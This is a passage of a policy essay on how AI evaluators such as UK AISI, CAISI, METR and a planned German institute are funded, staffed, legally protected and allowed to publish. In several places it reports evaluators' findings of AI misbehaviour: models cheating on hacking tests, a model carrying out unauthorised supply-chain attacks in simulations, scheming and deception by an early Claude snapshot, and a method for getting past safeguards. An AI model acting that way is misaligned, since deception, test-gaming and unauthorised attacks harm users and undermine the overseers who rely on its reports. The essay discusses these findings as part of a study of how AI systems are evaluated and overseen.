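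UK AISI has said since its early days that it does not designate models as safe. This makes it harder for anyone to argue later that they relied on its approval, although a disclaimer won't always defeat a claim, especially one for personal injury. There is also a good scientific reason not to call a model safe. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a successful attempt proves a model can do a task, so tests establish a lower bound on its abilities. If a model fails to design a pathogen in 50 attempts, a better prompt might still succeed on the 51st. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, and recommends that each finding state the conditions under which it holds.

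### Protection for testers who act in good faith

In early 2024, independent testers worried mainly about legal action by developers. Companies' terms of use forbade many requests that testers need to make, such as asking for instructions to build a weapon. A researcher who made such requests could lose their account or, in theory, be sued. That March, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, and hundreds of people signed an open letter in support. They wanted developers to promise not to sue testers who worked in good faith and reported flaws responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. They also wanted independent reviewers to help decide who qualified.

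Developers have since adopted part of this. Those that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, promise not to retaliate legally or technically against independent evaluators who test released models and publish what they find. Evaluators must meet conditions such as not misusing confidential user data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. In January 2026 HackerOne, a platform where companies reward outsiders for finding flaws, published standard safe-harbour terms that any company can adopt for AI research.

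Such promises cover only the developer's own legal claims. They would not have stopped GitHub from suing over the agents' activity in July 2026, and they don't bind prosecutors. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but the policy covers only testing designed to avoid harm, and a later administration can withdraw it. In December 2025, Britain's security minister said the government was considering a statutory defence for security researchers.

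American legislators have been slower to act than developers. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended safe harbours for third-party evaluators and protection for whistleblowers. California's SB 53, passed three months later, protected whistleblowers but not evaluators. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* still listed safe harbours as work to be done. It said that only evaluators who follow established best practice should qualify, and warned against leaving a gap in which nobody is liable.

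The FRONTIER Act's shield against lawsuits would make licensed IVOs easier to insure and might attract more evaluators. But if an IVO carelessly passed a dangerous model, the victims would have to recover nearly all their losses from the developer.

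## Hiring, pay and the case for a state-owned company

Developers have a good reason to invite back an evaluator that finds flaws their own engineers missed. Most of the people who can find such flaws are also people developers want to hire, at salaries few governments pay. An evaluator's legal form affects how well it can compete for them because it determines whose pay scale and recruitment rules it has to follow.

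### Do better testers get better access?

Bitkom, the German industry association, argues that developers share unreleased models with UK AISI because of its papers at leading AI conferences, its study in the journal *Science* and its practical skill. It therefore wants Germany to begin by recruiting a technical head with an international reputation, who could attract a strong founding team.

METR is better evidence for this claim than UK AISI is, because no government backs it. The four developers that gave METR access to their internal models in early 2026 probably all chose it for its reputation for difficult technical work. They may simply have wanted a reassuring outside test, but that would not explain why they all chose the same small nonprofit.

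UK AISI's history fits the claim less well. By April 2024 it had hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but several companies had not let it test their newest models before release. In September 2026 the institute could not get Mythos 5.1, although it had tested Mythos 5. CAISI has roughly 30 staff and receives unreleased models, so an evaluator can evidently get access without a large team of experts.

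Access also helps an evaluator recruit. A researcher who wants to study unreleased models has few places to do so outside the developers, and UK AISI promoted its direct access to advanced models in *Director AISI*, its June 2026 advert for a new head. Good staff may therefore be partly a result of good access. Skilled testers do seem to get more access from a willing developer, but they can't overcome an objection from the developer's government.

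### How a British ministry hires researchers

In June 2026 UK AISI put its total staff at about 200, while Bitkom puts it at more than 250. With 200 staff, AISI's annual budget of £66 million comes to £330,000 per person, which has to cover research grants and equipment as well as pay. According to its *About* page, AISI also has priority access to government computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, so it doesn't have to buy all its computing power.

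Most technical recruits get between £65,000 and £145,000. The institute reaches these sums by adding a "technical allowance" to a much lower base salary. In a 2025 advert for a Research Engineer, the top package of £145,000 was £68,770 in base salary and £76,230 in allowance. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base, so it is worth about £20,000 a year to that engineer. It would be worth £42,000 if it applied to the whole package.

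Other staff earn less. The AI Security Institute's *People Operations Lead* advert listed a salary of £54,415 to £64,995. The institute offered its next director £100,000 to £162,500, so a senior researcher can earn more than the director. Frontier developers commonly advertise research salaries above $300,000, plus shares. Cavanaugh and Camilleri nevertheless credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government.

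The British civil service normally hires through fair and open competition, which can take months. The researchers UK AISI wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission regulates civil-service recruitment, and a 2010 act lets it exempt appointments from competition when the needs of the service justify it. In 2024 the science ministry argued that the institute had an urgent task and needed skills it could not find elsewhere in government.

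The Commission responded with "class approvals", in which it approves a type of job and a way of assessing candidates in advance. The institute can then hire a limited number of people without asking about each one. Candidates still have to pass several technical and behavioural interviews, and the institute must report whom it appoints. The Commission later raised the limit and let other organisations use the same method. UK AISI already accounted for many of its ministry's exceptions before these approvals expanded, according to DSIT's *Response* to a freedom-of-information request about appointments in 2024.

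Some of the institute's most senior people joined this way. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 UK AISI appointments, all for 24 months, including the heads of testing and alignment and the chief information security officer. The list also includes ordinary research engineers, because the Commission counts people as senior by salary as well as rank. The other 18 people on the list were all on secondment to other government programmes.

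Two years is long enough to develop a new test, but an evaluator that often loses staff also loses their contacts at the developers. To keep someone longer, the institute generally has to seek another exception or hold an open competition that the person might lose.

The ministry achieved all this without making UK AISI a company or asking Parliament for a new act, because existing law allowed exceptions and the Commission, as regulator, was willing to grant them. But the Commission could become less willing, and the institute has no statute of its own to guarantee its freedom to recruit.

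### Pay and contracts elsewhere

CAISI's budget of $10 million a year comes to about $330,000 per employee. UK AISI has more, at £330,000 per employee, but the gap per person is much smaller than the gap between the two budgets. CAISI's main disadvantage is its small staff. If four of its 30 employees leave for a developer, it may lose everyone who knows how to run a particular kind of test.

Federal law usually limits a NIST scientist's salary to $197,200 in 2026. NIST has its own pay bands, which give its managers more freedom to set starting salaries than managers at most agencies have, but the ceiling still applies. The government can approve "critical position pay" of up to about $250,000 for a post that requires exceptional expertise. In December 2023, the federal personnel office let agencies hire AI specialists without the usual ranking of applicants, which saves time but doesn't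 raise pay.

CAISI can also borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets an employee of a university or an eligible nonprofit work at a federal agency for up to two years at a time while keeping their usual salary. The act doesn't cover companies, so CAISI could borrow a professor from Stanford but not an engineer from Google DeepMind.

Job security has been another problem. New federal employees usually serve a probationary period during which the government can dismiss them easily. In February 2025, many of the centre's staff were new, so reports that NIST might dismiss hundreds of probationary employees put the centre's future in doubt. Anyone choosing between CAISI and a developer then would have had to weigh this risk as well as the lower pay.

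The EU AI Office hires many of its specialists as contract agents. Under EU staff rules, they earn roughly €4,000 to €9,000 a month before allowances, and these contracts are usually limited to six years. They pay a fairly low EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax, so the pay is worth more than it looks. Candidates normally need EU citizenship. The Commission can also appoint outside experts, so it doesn't have to match developers' salaries for every specialist it needs.

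METR's board sets its staff's pay. American tax law requires a charity's pay to be reasonable for the work, but the charity can use what companies pay for similar jobs as evidence. METR has advertised research posts at more than $250,000 a year, well above CAISI's usual ceiling. As a nonprofit, it can't offer shares, which are often a large part of a developer's pay package. Apollo has been able to offer them since its conversion, provided its investors agree to give up part of the company.

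| Evaluator | Who sets the pay | Pay for technical staff | Typical contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | The science ministry | £65,000–£145,000 for most offers | 24 months for staff hired by exception |
| CAISI | US federal law and NIST's pay bands | Usually up to $197,200 | Permanent, fixed-term or on loan |
| EU AI Office | EU staff rules | Roughly €4,000–€9,000 a month before allowances | Often up to six years |
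| METR | Its board | More than $250,000 in adverts for researchers | Ordinary private employment |

### Citizenship and security clearance

The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Not every job needs security vetting. For the two lower levels of vetting, candidates usually need at least two recent years of residence in Britain. Developed vetting, which gives regular access to top-secret material, usually requires ten years.

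These rules fit badly with two-year appointments. Suppose UK AISI hires a biologist from Boston in January 2027. She could start testing models with published questions immediately, but she would normally not qualify for security clearance until January 2029, when her appointment ends. The institute would need someone else for the classified part of her work, even if she knew more about the subject.

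CAISI has a smaller pool of candidates because American agencies can rarely employ foreigners, and many researchers at the leading developers are not US citizens. Citizens also have to wait for clearance. In late 2024, even the fastest 90% of top-secret cases took about eight months on average. An agency can sometimes grant a temporary clearance or give a new employee unclassified work in the meantime.

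Changing an evaluator's legal form would do little to shorten these waits, since the government vets a contractor's staff much as it vets its own. But a nonprofit can hire foreigners for unclassified work more easily than a government agency can. METR needs only a visa to hire a German researcher, whom CAISI normally could not employ.

### When testers come from developers and go back

Evaluators recruit from developers because few other places teach people how frontier models work. A developer may find it easier to trust a former colleague, but it also has to consider that someone who examines its unreleased model could be working for a competitor a few months later. Short contracts make such moves more common.

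British civil servants have to declare their financial interests. For one or two years after leaving, depending on their rank, they may need permission to take an outside job, and the ministry can impose a waiting period or restrict contact with former colleagues. When Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs UK AISI, took charge of its predecessor in 2023, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models.

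American rules on financial conflicts of interest are stricter. A federal employee commits a crime by taking part in a matter that affects their own finances, unless an exemption or waiver applies. Small holdings of publicly traded shares are exempt, but shares in a private company are not. As long as Anthropic remained private, a former Anthropic engineer who still held shares would therefore need a waiver to test Claude. New employees must normally also stay out of matters involving their former employer for a year. If CAISI hired engineers from OpenAI, it might have to keep them from testing OpenAI's models, even though those are the models they would understand best.

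These engineers could join a developer immediately after leaving CAISI. They could never represent the developer before the government on a specific matter in which they had played a substantial part, but they could advise their new colleagues behind the scenes. They would still be banned from disclosing trade secrets they had learned in government.

METR is in California, where most agreements not to work for a competitor are void. It can require its staff to keep secrets, but it can't stop them from leaving to join a developer immediately. The waiting periods that *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends would therefore probably need legislation. A German GmbH could write a waiting period into its contracts, but German law would limit it to two years and require the company to pay the person at least half of their former salary during that time.

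### The German pay rule

By early December 2026, the German government had announced no decision on a permanent legal form for DE-AISI. On 31 August it announced that the institute would begin in Berlin, according to Pralle and colleagues, but it has not decided where the expanded institute will go. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) reported on 27 October that the government had no concrete long-term plans for the institute's organisation, staff or funding and wanted to build it up gradually.

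The digital minister wants to recruit world-class experts, but the highest regular grade in the federal pay agreement reaches only about €8,000 a month. UK AISI's top technical package is worth about €14,000. Demand has also raised pay for AI safety specialists, by 45% since 2023 according to an industry report by the payroll company Rise, cited by Pralle and colleagues.

A state-owned company is not automatically bound by the federal pay agreement. But the *Besserstellungsverbot* (literally a "ban on better treatment") normally stops organisations funded mainly by federal grants from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees earn. Parliament includes this rule in budget legislation, and ministries make it a condition of their grants. Without it, a ministry could avoid the public pay scale by setting up a private organisation and funding it to do the same work.

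Whether the rule applies depends on where an organisation's money comes from, so it can cover a company, an association or a foundation. Suppose DE-AISI were a grant-funded GmbH and wanted to offer an engineer €160,000. If a comparable federal job paid €100,000, the company would need an exemption to pay the extra €60,000.

### What the SPRIND act changed

Supporters of a GmbH want to copy SPRIND, the Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation, which funds risky projects that might create new industries or solve major social problems. The government founded it in 2019 as a GmbH in Leipzig. It had been a company for four years when Parliament passed a special act to free it from some of the rules on pay and budgets.

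Section 5 of the *SPRIND-Freiheitsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2023) lets SPRIND pay employees and managing directors more than comparable federal staff when there are compelling reasons, and do the same for its subsidiaries. The pay rule still exists, but SPRIND can decide on exceptions itself without having to persuade a ministry each time. Pralle and colleagues explain that lawmakers wanted SPRIND to be able to conclude contracts quickly in highly competitive fields.

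Section 3 concerns money left over at the end of the year. German ministries and grant recipients generally have to spend their money in the year for which Parliament provided it. The federal budget code allows an exception called self-administration, which lets an organisation keep funds for later years and use them for the same general purpose. The SPRIND act permits this for up to 30% of the money for promoting disruptive innovation. Laguna, SPRIND's founding director, called this flexibility urgently needed in a statement to the Bundestag on the draft act.

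If a developer postponed a model from November to February, DE-AISI could carry over the money it had reserved for the test. With a budget of €75 million a year, it could carry over up to €22.5 million if the 30% limit applied to the whole budget.

Parliament could not simply copy SPRIND's act and change the name to DE-AISI. SPRIND mainly funds other people's projects, and section 3 covers only that funding. DE-AISI would spend most of its money on its own staff, computers and tests, so its act would have to cover these expressly. The carry-over also protects only money that the institute already has. Wählisch argues that stable funding would protect DE-AISI from abrupt political changes, but the government would have to commit to that funding for several years.

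### What a company would gain, and who would control it

*AI Security Institute* (2025), an entry by the think tank Kira in parliament's lobbying register, recommends a federally owned company (GmbH) modelled on SPRIND, with an exemption from the pay rule. Kira sent the proposal to several ministries in March 2025, more than a year before the government decided to create the institute.

Bitkom wants the cabinet to found the company quickly and Parliament to pass the pay exemption separately. It proposes at least €100 million for the first two years and €75 million a year after that. The government would release the money in stages, as the institute hired top specialists.

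If the cabinet founded the company before Parliament passed the exemption, the company would have to recruit its leaders on ordinary federal pay and might fail to hire the people it needed to receive the rest of its money. Parliament could prevent this by passing the exemption first, or the government could fund the first few appointments unconditionally.

A GmbH would have some advantages even without an act. It could sign agreements with developers in its own name, design its own career structure and recruit without the formal procedures of a federal authority. Limited liability would partly protect the federal budget. But the company would still normally have to follow public procurement rules when buying computers, because EU law treats most state-funded companies of this kind as public buyers.

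As sole shareholder, the state would keep control of the company through its powers over the managing director. The SPRIND act adds supervision by the research ministry, which checks whether SPRIND obeys the law and also supervises the substance of its work, although the act directs it to concentrate on sound procedures and economical spending. The ministry has an unlimited right to information, and the federal audit office can inspect the accounts.

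This could be too much control for an evaluator. A minister embarrassed by a finding could instruct the director to drop a line of research. The company's articles could forbid such instructions, but the government, as sole shareholder, could change them at any time. An act would give better protection, since the government would need a majority in Parliament to change it. The same act could limit what the ministry may ask to see, which would matter to a developer that had shared confidential test results.

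Pralle and colleagues favour a GmbH but accept that its benefits don't come from the legal form alone. SPRIND's history supports that caveat, because it was a GmbH both before and after the 2023 act changed its freedom over pay.

### A public-law body with the same freedoms

Pralle and colleagues leave open whether a public-law body could have comparable freedoms. There seems to be no legal reason why it couldn't. Parliament could create DE-AISI as an independent public institution, let it decide on exceptions to federal pay scales, and allow it to carry over unspent money. The act creating it could also define its duties and limit ministers' power to instruct it.

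German research law already grants some of these freedoms regardless of legal form. A 2012 act gives the country's main publicly funded research organisations more control over their budgets and lets them use private income to pay above the federal scale. These organisations include associations, companies and public-law foundations such as the German Cancer Research Center. The pay provision would not help DE-AISI much, because its most obvious source of private income would be the companies it tests. But it shows that Parliament can relax the pay rule for a public-law body.

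The practical difference is that DE-AISI could start as a company before Parliament votes. Germany's constitution requires a federal act to create a new public-law institution, whereas the cabinet could found a GmbH within weeks and ask for the act later. The current arrangement makes that head start less valuable because a small team is already at work, but founding a company early would separate the institute sooner from the two enforcement agencies it draws on.

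Supporters of a German GmbH take UK AISI as their model, but its predecessor recruited its team as part of a ministry. Bitkom praises UK AISI for assembling leading researchers in its first 11 weeks, and notes in the same paper that the prime minister personally helped to recruit them. A company might still suit Germany better, because German ministries have less freedom than British ones to pay large allowances. But that is a reason to change the German pay rule for DE-AISI, whatever its legal form.

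### Two older state testing bodies

Some governments have organised technical testing outside their ministries, as Britain has with the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and France with LNE. Both laboratories maintain national measurement standards, which factories use to check that their instruments measure length or temperature correctly.

NPL dates from 1900 and was a government laboratory until 1995, when the contractor Serco began to run it through a company. The government took ownership of that company in 2015. NPL's scientists are its employees, not civil servants, so it can set pay outside the civil-service grades, although the Treasury controls some senior public-sector salaries.

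NPL continued its international measurement work through these changes. Since 1999, national laboratories have recognised each other's certificates under an arrangement that depends on technical comparisons. For instance, several laboratories measure the same object and check whether their results agree. NPL took part both while Serco ran it and after the government took over. Other countries cared about the quality of its measurements and its designation as Britain's national laboratory, and neither depended on who owned the company.

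LNE has no shares, although it is often grouped with state-owned companies. A 1978 law made it an *établissement public à caractère industriel et commercial*, a public body that operates much like a business. Most of its staff have private-law contracts, it sells testing and certification to companies, and the state supervises its overall spending on pay. It also evaluates AI systems and belongs to INESIA. Its legal form, which has worked for nearly five decades, is close to the public-law alternative for DE-AISI.

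DE-AISI will face an access problem that NPL and LNE have not had to solve. Manufacturers bring their instruments and products to those laboratories because customers or regulators expect a certificate. Frontier developers can sell their models in Germany without a certificate from DE-AISI, so the institute would have to offer them something else, such as findings their staff had missed. If it charged developers for tests, as LNE charges manufacturers, it would have the same conflict of interest as a paid private evaluator.

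## Who decides what is published

Suppose an evaluator tests an unreleased model and finds that it sometimes deletes a user's files and then hides the mistake. Several people can delay, edit or stop the report before publication, and most of them have some reason to do so.

The developer usually reads the draft first. Its agreement with the evaluator may let the developer remove trade secrets and correct errors, or may require the developer's approval of the whole text. The agreement normally also forbids publication before the model's launch. A government evaluator then needs its superiors' consent. For UK AISI, that is the science ministry, and for CAISI, it is NIST, the commerce secretary and, lately, the White House. Security officials can classify details that might help an attacker.

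Funders can attach conditions to their money, though they rarely edit reports. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, built FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI. Its contract barred it from disclosing that funding until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying.

Many readers will see an evaluator's findings only in the developer's system card, the document a company publishes alongside a new model, and the developer decides how much space they get there. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, or it may have reported them in ways that the companies could not publish.

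### How governments choose the questions

A government that runs an evaluator as a departmental unit can limit what the unit publishes by changing the questions it investigates, without altering any reports. The renamings of 2025 were partly a use of this power.

When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, welcomed the prospect of it examining the dangers of using frontier models in defence. But she warned that superficial checks made in the name of security could clear such systems before they were ready, and she wanted evaluation kept apart from industry partnerships,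 which UK AISI depends on for access.

The British institute's research subjects changed less after its renaming than the announcement suggested. Since then, UK AISI has published work on whether chatbots misinform voters, how the phrasing of a question makes a model more sycophantic, and how much AI raises productivity at work. It has also put more effort into alignment, the problem of making models pursue the goals their developers intend, and in February 2026 it announced funding for 60 outside projects. No title on its blog mentions bias, either before or after the renaming.

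The American institute changed more, adopting a new mission that put innovation and competitiveness first. The shift had begun before the renaming. In March 2025, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, NIST told partner scientists to drop "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and to give priority to reducing "ideological bias". It made these changes in the research agreement that members of its testing consortium had to sign, so a contract meant to organise joint work also passed the administration's political priorities on to outside researchers.

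In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISI the new task of studying whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points and publishing the results where appropriate. CAISI reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American models did. Two months later it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American ones. Both companies' models were open-weight, so CAISI could test them without permission, and neither company could require a look at the draft in exchange for access.

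### The American centre stops publishing

In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the president's new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal account of 9 June relayed by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The directive followed growing concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. In the reply that Gizmodo quotes, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston did not address the pause, but called the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contributed.

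Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still evaluating frontier models as it always had. Developers therefore continued to give the government access to their models, and the government kept the results private.

The order cannot have been absolute, because six weeks later, on 23 July, CAISI (2026) and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model. In ten attempts at UK AISI's simulated 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In a second test, models had to produce working attacks on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

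For the comparison, the evaluators tested the American models with their safeguards switched off. The text of the assessment reports the American results mostly as group averages, but gives a detailed verdict on Kimi K3. This is a reasonable way to report on a new Chinese model, but it also meant that CAISI published a frank account of a company whose cooperation it did not need and comparatively little about each of the American developers it relied on. The administration may have allowed the report to be published because its findings were favorable to American developers, or because the British could have published without CAISI, but it has not explained the exception.

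Members of both parties objected to the White House's wider halt on the centre's publishing. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to let the centre publish again as far as possible. He argued in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from his office, that other researchers build on the centre's findings and that companies learn from them which Chinese models to avoid. He also noted that the executive order lets the director of the NSA decide when to share its classified assessments with developers and researchers.

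In August, Khanna (2026), the leading Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the commerce secretary about press reports that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, the subject the administration itself had assigned to the centre a year before. The Kimi K3 assessment, which covers only hacking, is consistent with those reports. Khanna asked for the reasons by 1 September. He also asked why the White House had removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns became the centre's head.

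Garance Burke reported in an Associated Press story, carried by ABC News on 8 November 2026, that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff who answered informally to a White House office. The last point came from two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. In August, Khanna had cited reports that a nomination for the permanent post was several weeks away.

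Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions about serious matters such as bioweapons, and that someone might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope was to have "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" carry out policy for the public's benefit. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

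The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force, had asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership. According to Reuters, an official had earlier told The Information that problems in coordinating with the Commerce Department were the reason for bringing the centre's senior staff closer. Reuters added that Trump had just put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy across the government.

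The vacancy described by the Associated Press is a matter of public record. Its phrase "stopped publishing" is slightly too strong for the summer, given the Kimi K3 assessment, and Congress began asking questions in June, not August. The story's account of the reporting line relies on anonymous sources, though The Information's independent reporting supports it. Nobody has produced an example of an official altering a CAISI finding. But Cairncross, one of the two officials to whom the centre's senior staff were due to report, helped stop the reports, so a dispute over a future report would go to someone who has already taken a side.

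### What the British ministry lets out

UK AISI has the same legal form as CAISI and has published far more. Its first technical results, released in May 2024, covered five models and identified them only by colour. By the end of that year, it was publishing joint reports on named models with its American counterpart.

By 2026 UK AISI was naming models in unflattering headlines. In February it described an automated method for getting past the safeguards of the best-defended systems. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability. On 28 September it announced that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software other people rely on) more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Four days earlier, Politico had reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from the institute. UK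 AISI published the finding even though it badly needed OpenAI's goodwill that week, and it regained access in October.

In its report on the July 2026 testing incident, the institute also admitted several mistakes of its own. In October it published a further study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

The AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it would publish only a selection of its results and leave out proprietary, sensitive and national-security information. A comparison of open and closed models that it published in July 2026 draws on internal tests from 2025, so some results go unpublished for months. Elections can also cause delays, because British civil servants publish as little as possible during a campaign. The institute's blog has no entries between 20 May and 23 August 2024, a period that includes the general election campaign, although the summer holidays and a new government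 may account for some of the gap.

UK AISI's ministers chose to let it publish, and no law would prevent their successors from choosing differently. Distance from politicians does not explain its publication record, because it was at least as close to the head of government and the intelligence services as CAISI was. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director from September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, according to Transformer.

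Parliament could protect publication without moving the institute out of its ministry, as it has done for official statistics. Many government statisticians work in ordinary departments, but under a 2007 act and its code of practice they decide when to release official statistics, not ministers. They announce the dates in advance, and ministers normally see the figures no more than 24 hours early. A similar rule for model evaluations would have to allow for trade secrets and classified material, which statistics such as crime figures seldom contain. It would still make an order like the American one of June 2026 unlawful, or at least easy to notice.

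### Developers' rights over a nonprofit's text

A developer can block METR from publishing if their contract allows it, although no minister has that power. METR disclosed such a term in its August 2025 report on GPT-5. It had worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text because the company had shared sensitive information. METR said that no other report on its website at the time had been subject to this requirement.

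A right to approve a report is much stronger than a right to check it for secrets. It lets a developer hold the report back until the evaluator changes a conclusion or interest in the model has faded. OpenAI had little reason to do that with GPT-5, because METR concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through the risks METR had examined. The approval clause was therefore never tested against a result that OpenAI would have wanted to block.

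OpenAI said in November 2025 that its general practice is to have outside testers sign confidentiality agreements and to review what they want to publish for confidential material and factual accuracy. Both are legitimate grounds for review, but accuracy is open to dispute. If an evaluator writes that a model "deceived" its user and the developer would prefer "gave an incorrect account", the two may disagree about whether the change corrects a fact or softens a judgement.

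Apollo's findings have often reached the public in the developer's own documents. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 included Apollo's advice against releasing an early snapshot of the model, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, said that Apollo had given no formal assessment. Because the model so often said it might be in a test, Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. A developer that wanted only reassuring quotations would have left out both passages. But Apollo's advice on Opus 4 concerned a version that Anthropic never sold, and Anthropic could present the problem as largely fixed.

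*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that companies get a structured chance to correct factual errors in an audit report but no undue influence over its conclusions. Auditors could publish a summarised or redacted version, while the company's board, its executives and sometimes a regulator would receive the full text. That way, at least someone other than the managers responsible for the launch would know what the public version leaves out.

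### Do evaluators soften their findings?

An evaluator that depends on developers for future access has a reason to soften its reports, whatever its contract allows. Adan and colleagues note that an evaluator may publish freely while relying on precarious infrastructure. This describes METR reasonably well.

So far, the claim that such dependence makes evaluators softer on developers rests more on argument than on measurement. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that public information rarely reveals whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. To find out, a researcher would need to compare drafts with published reports, and no such comparison exists for AI.

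In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Four economists, including Esther Duflo, ran an experiment there from 2009 to 2011. In half of the plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent technicians to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a plant was within the legal limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't show how much of the effect came from freeing auditors from their clients and how much from their fear of being checked. Still, the result is good reason to worry about developers choosing their own evaluators.

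AI evaluators differ from those auditors in ways that should help, since few depend on a single developer and they care a great deal about their reputation among other researchers. On the day OpenAI launched o3, METR reported that the model had cheated in 1–2% of its attempts at METR's tasks. UK AISI's report on Astra is stronger evidence that evaluators will publish criticism, because the institute had more to lose. But published criticism shows only that evaluators do not suppress everything. If evaluators soften their findings, they are more likely to do it by choosing a cautious verb, shortening a section, or not running a follow-up experiment, which outsiders could not detect.

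### A legal duty to publish

Federal law requires the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes and other transport accidents, to report on the facts and circumstances of every accident it investigates and to make those reports public. Congress created the NTSB in 1967 and fully separated it from the transport department in 1975, reasoning that an investigator cannot do its job properly inside a department it may have to criticise. When the board sends a recommendation to the transport secretary, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days.

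The law also requires the board to send Congress a copy of any budget request or prepared testimony when it sends one to the president, and no official may insist on reviewing it first. Manufacturers lend engineers to help establish the facts but take no part in the board's analysis. In return for being included, they accept limits on what they say publicly. In June 2024 Boeing gave reporters details of the investigation into a panel that had blown out of one of its airliners in flight. The board responded by cutting off the company's access to the investigation's records and barring it from questioning witnesses at the hearing.

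This duty has exceptions, such as cockpit recordings, which the board may not release, although it publishes transcripts of the relevant parts. Nobody may use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies less reason to fight over the wording. A president can still change who sits on the board, as Trump did when he dismissed Alvin Brown in May 2025.

Congress could add a duty to publish to the bill that would write CAISI into law, but a developer that expected CAISI to publish everything could refuse the test. An airline cannot avoid a critical NTSB report by declining to take part, because the NTSB can issue subpoenas. A narrower duty would deter fewer developers. The law might require CAISI to state, within 30 days of a model's release, which version it tested, for how long, with what access and with what overall result, and to give a reason for anything it left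 out.

### Testers that buy the product

Crash-test programmes avoid the problem by buying cars from dealers. Euro NCAP, which European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups support, published its first ratings in February 1997. A Volvo earned four stars within months, though manufacturers had complained that the tests were too severe for any car to do so. The Rover 100 got one star, its sales fell sharply, and its maker ended production before the end of 1997.

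The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American nonprofit funded by car insurers, also buys most of the cars it tests. In 2012 it introduced a crash test in which only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. The first 11 cars tested were mid-sized luxury or near-luxury models, and only three earned one of the top two ratings. Manufacturers then strengthened their designs, but some did so only on the side the institute tested. When the institute ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, only one did well. AI developers can likewise train their models to do well on a published test, so evaluators have a better case for keeping some methods secret than for keeping results secret.

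An open-weight model is the closest AI equivalent of a car bought from a dealer. A closed model stays with the company, and even paying customers use it on the company's terms. Buying access also works only after launch. Even Euro NCAP needs manufacturers' help to have a rating ready before a car goes on sale.

### The test centre that Huawei owned

In 2010 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury to find security flaws in the equipment it sold to British phone networks. Huawei owned and funded the centre and employed its staff. They held British security clearances and could read the company's source code, which is deeper access than most AI evaluators get.

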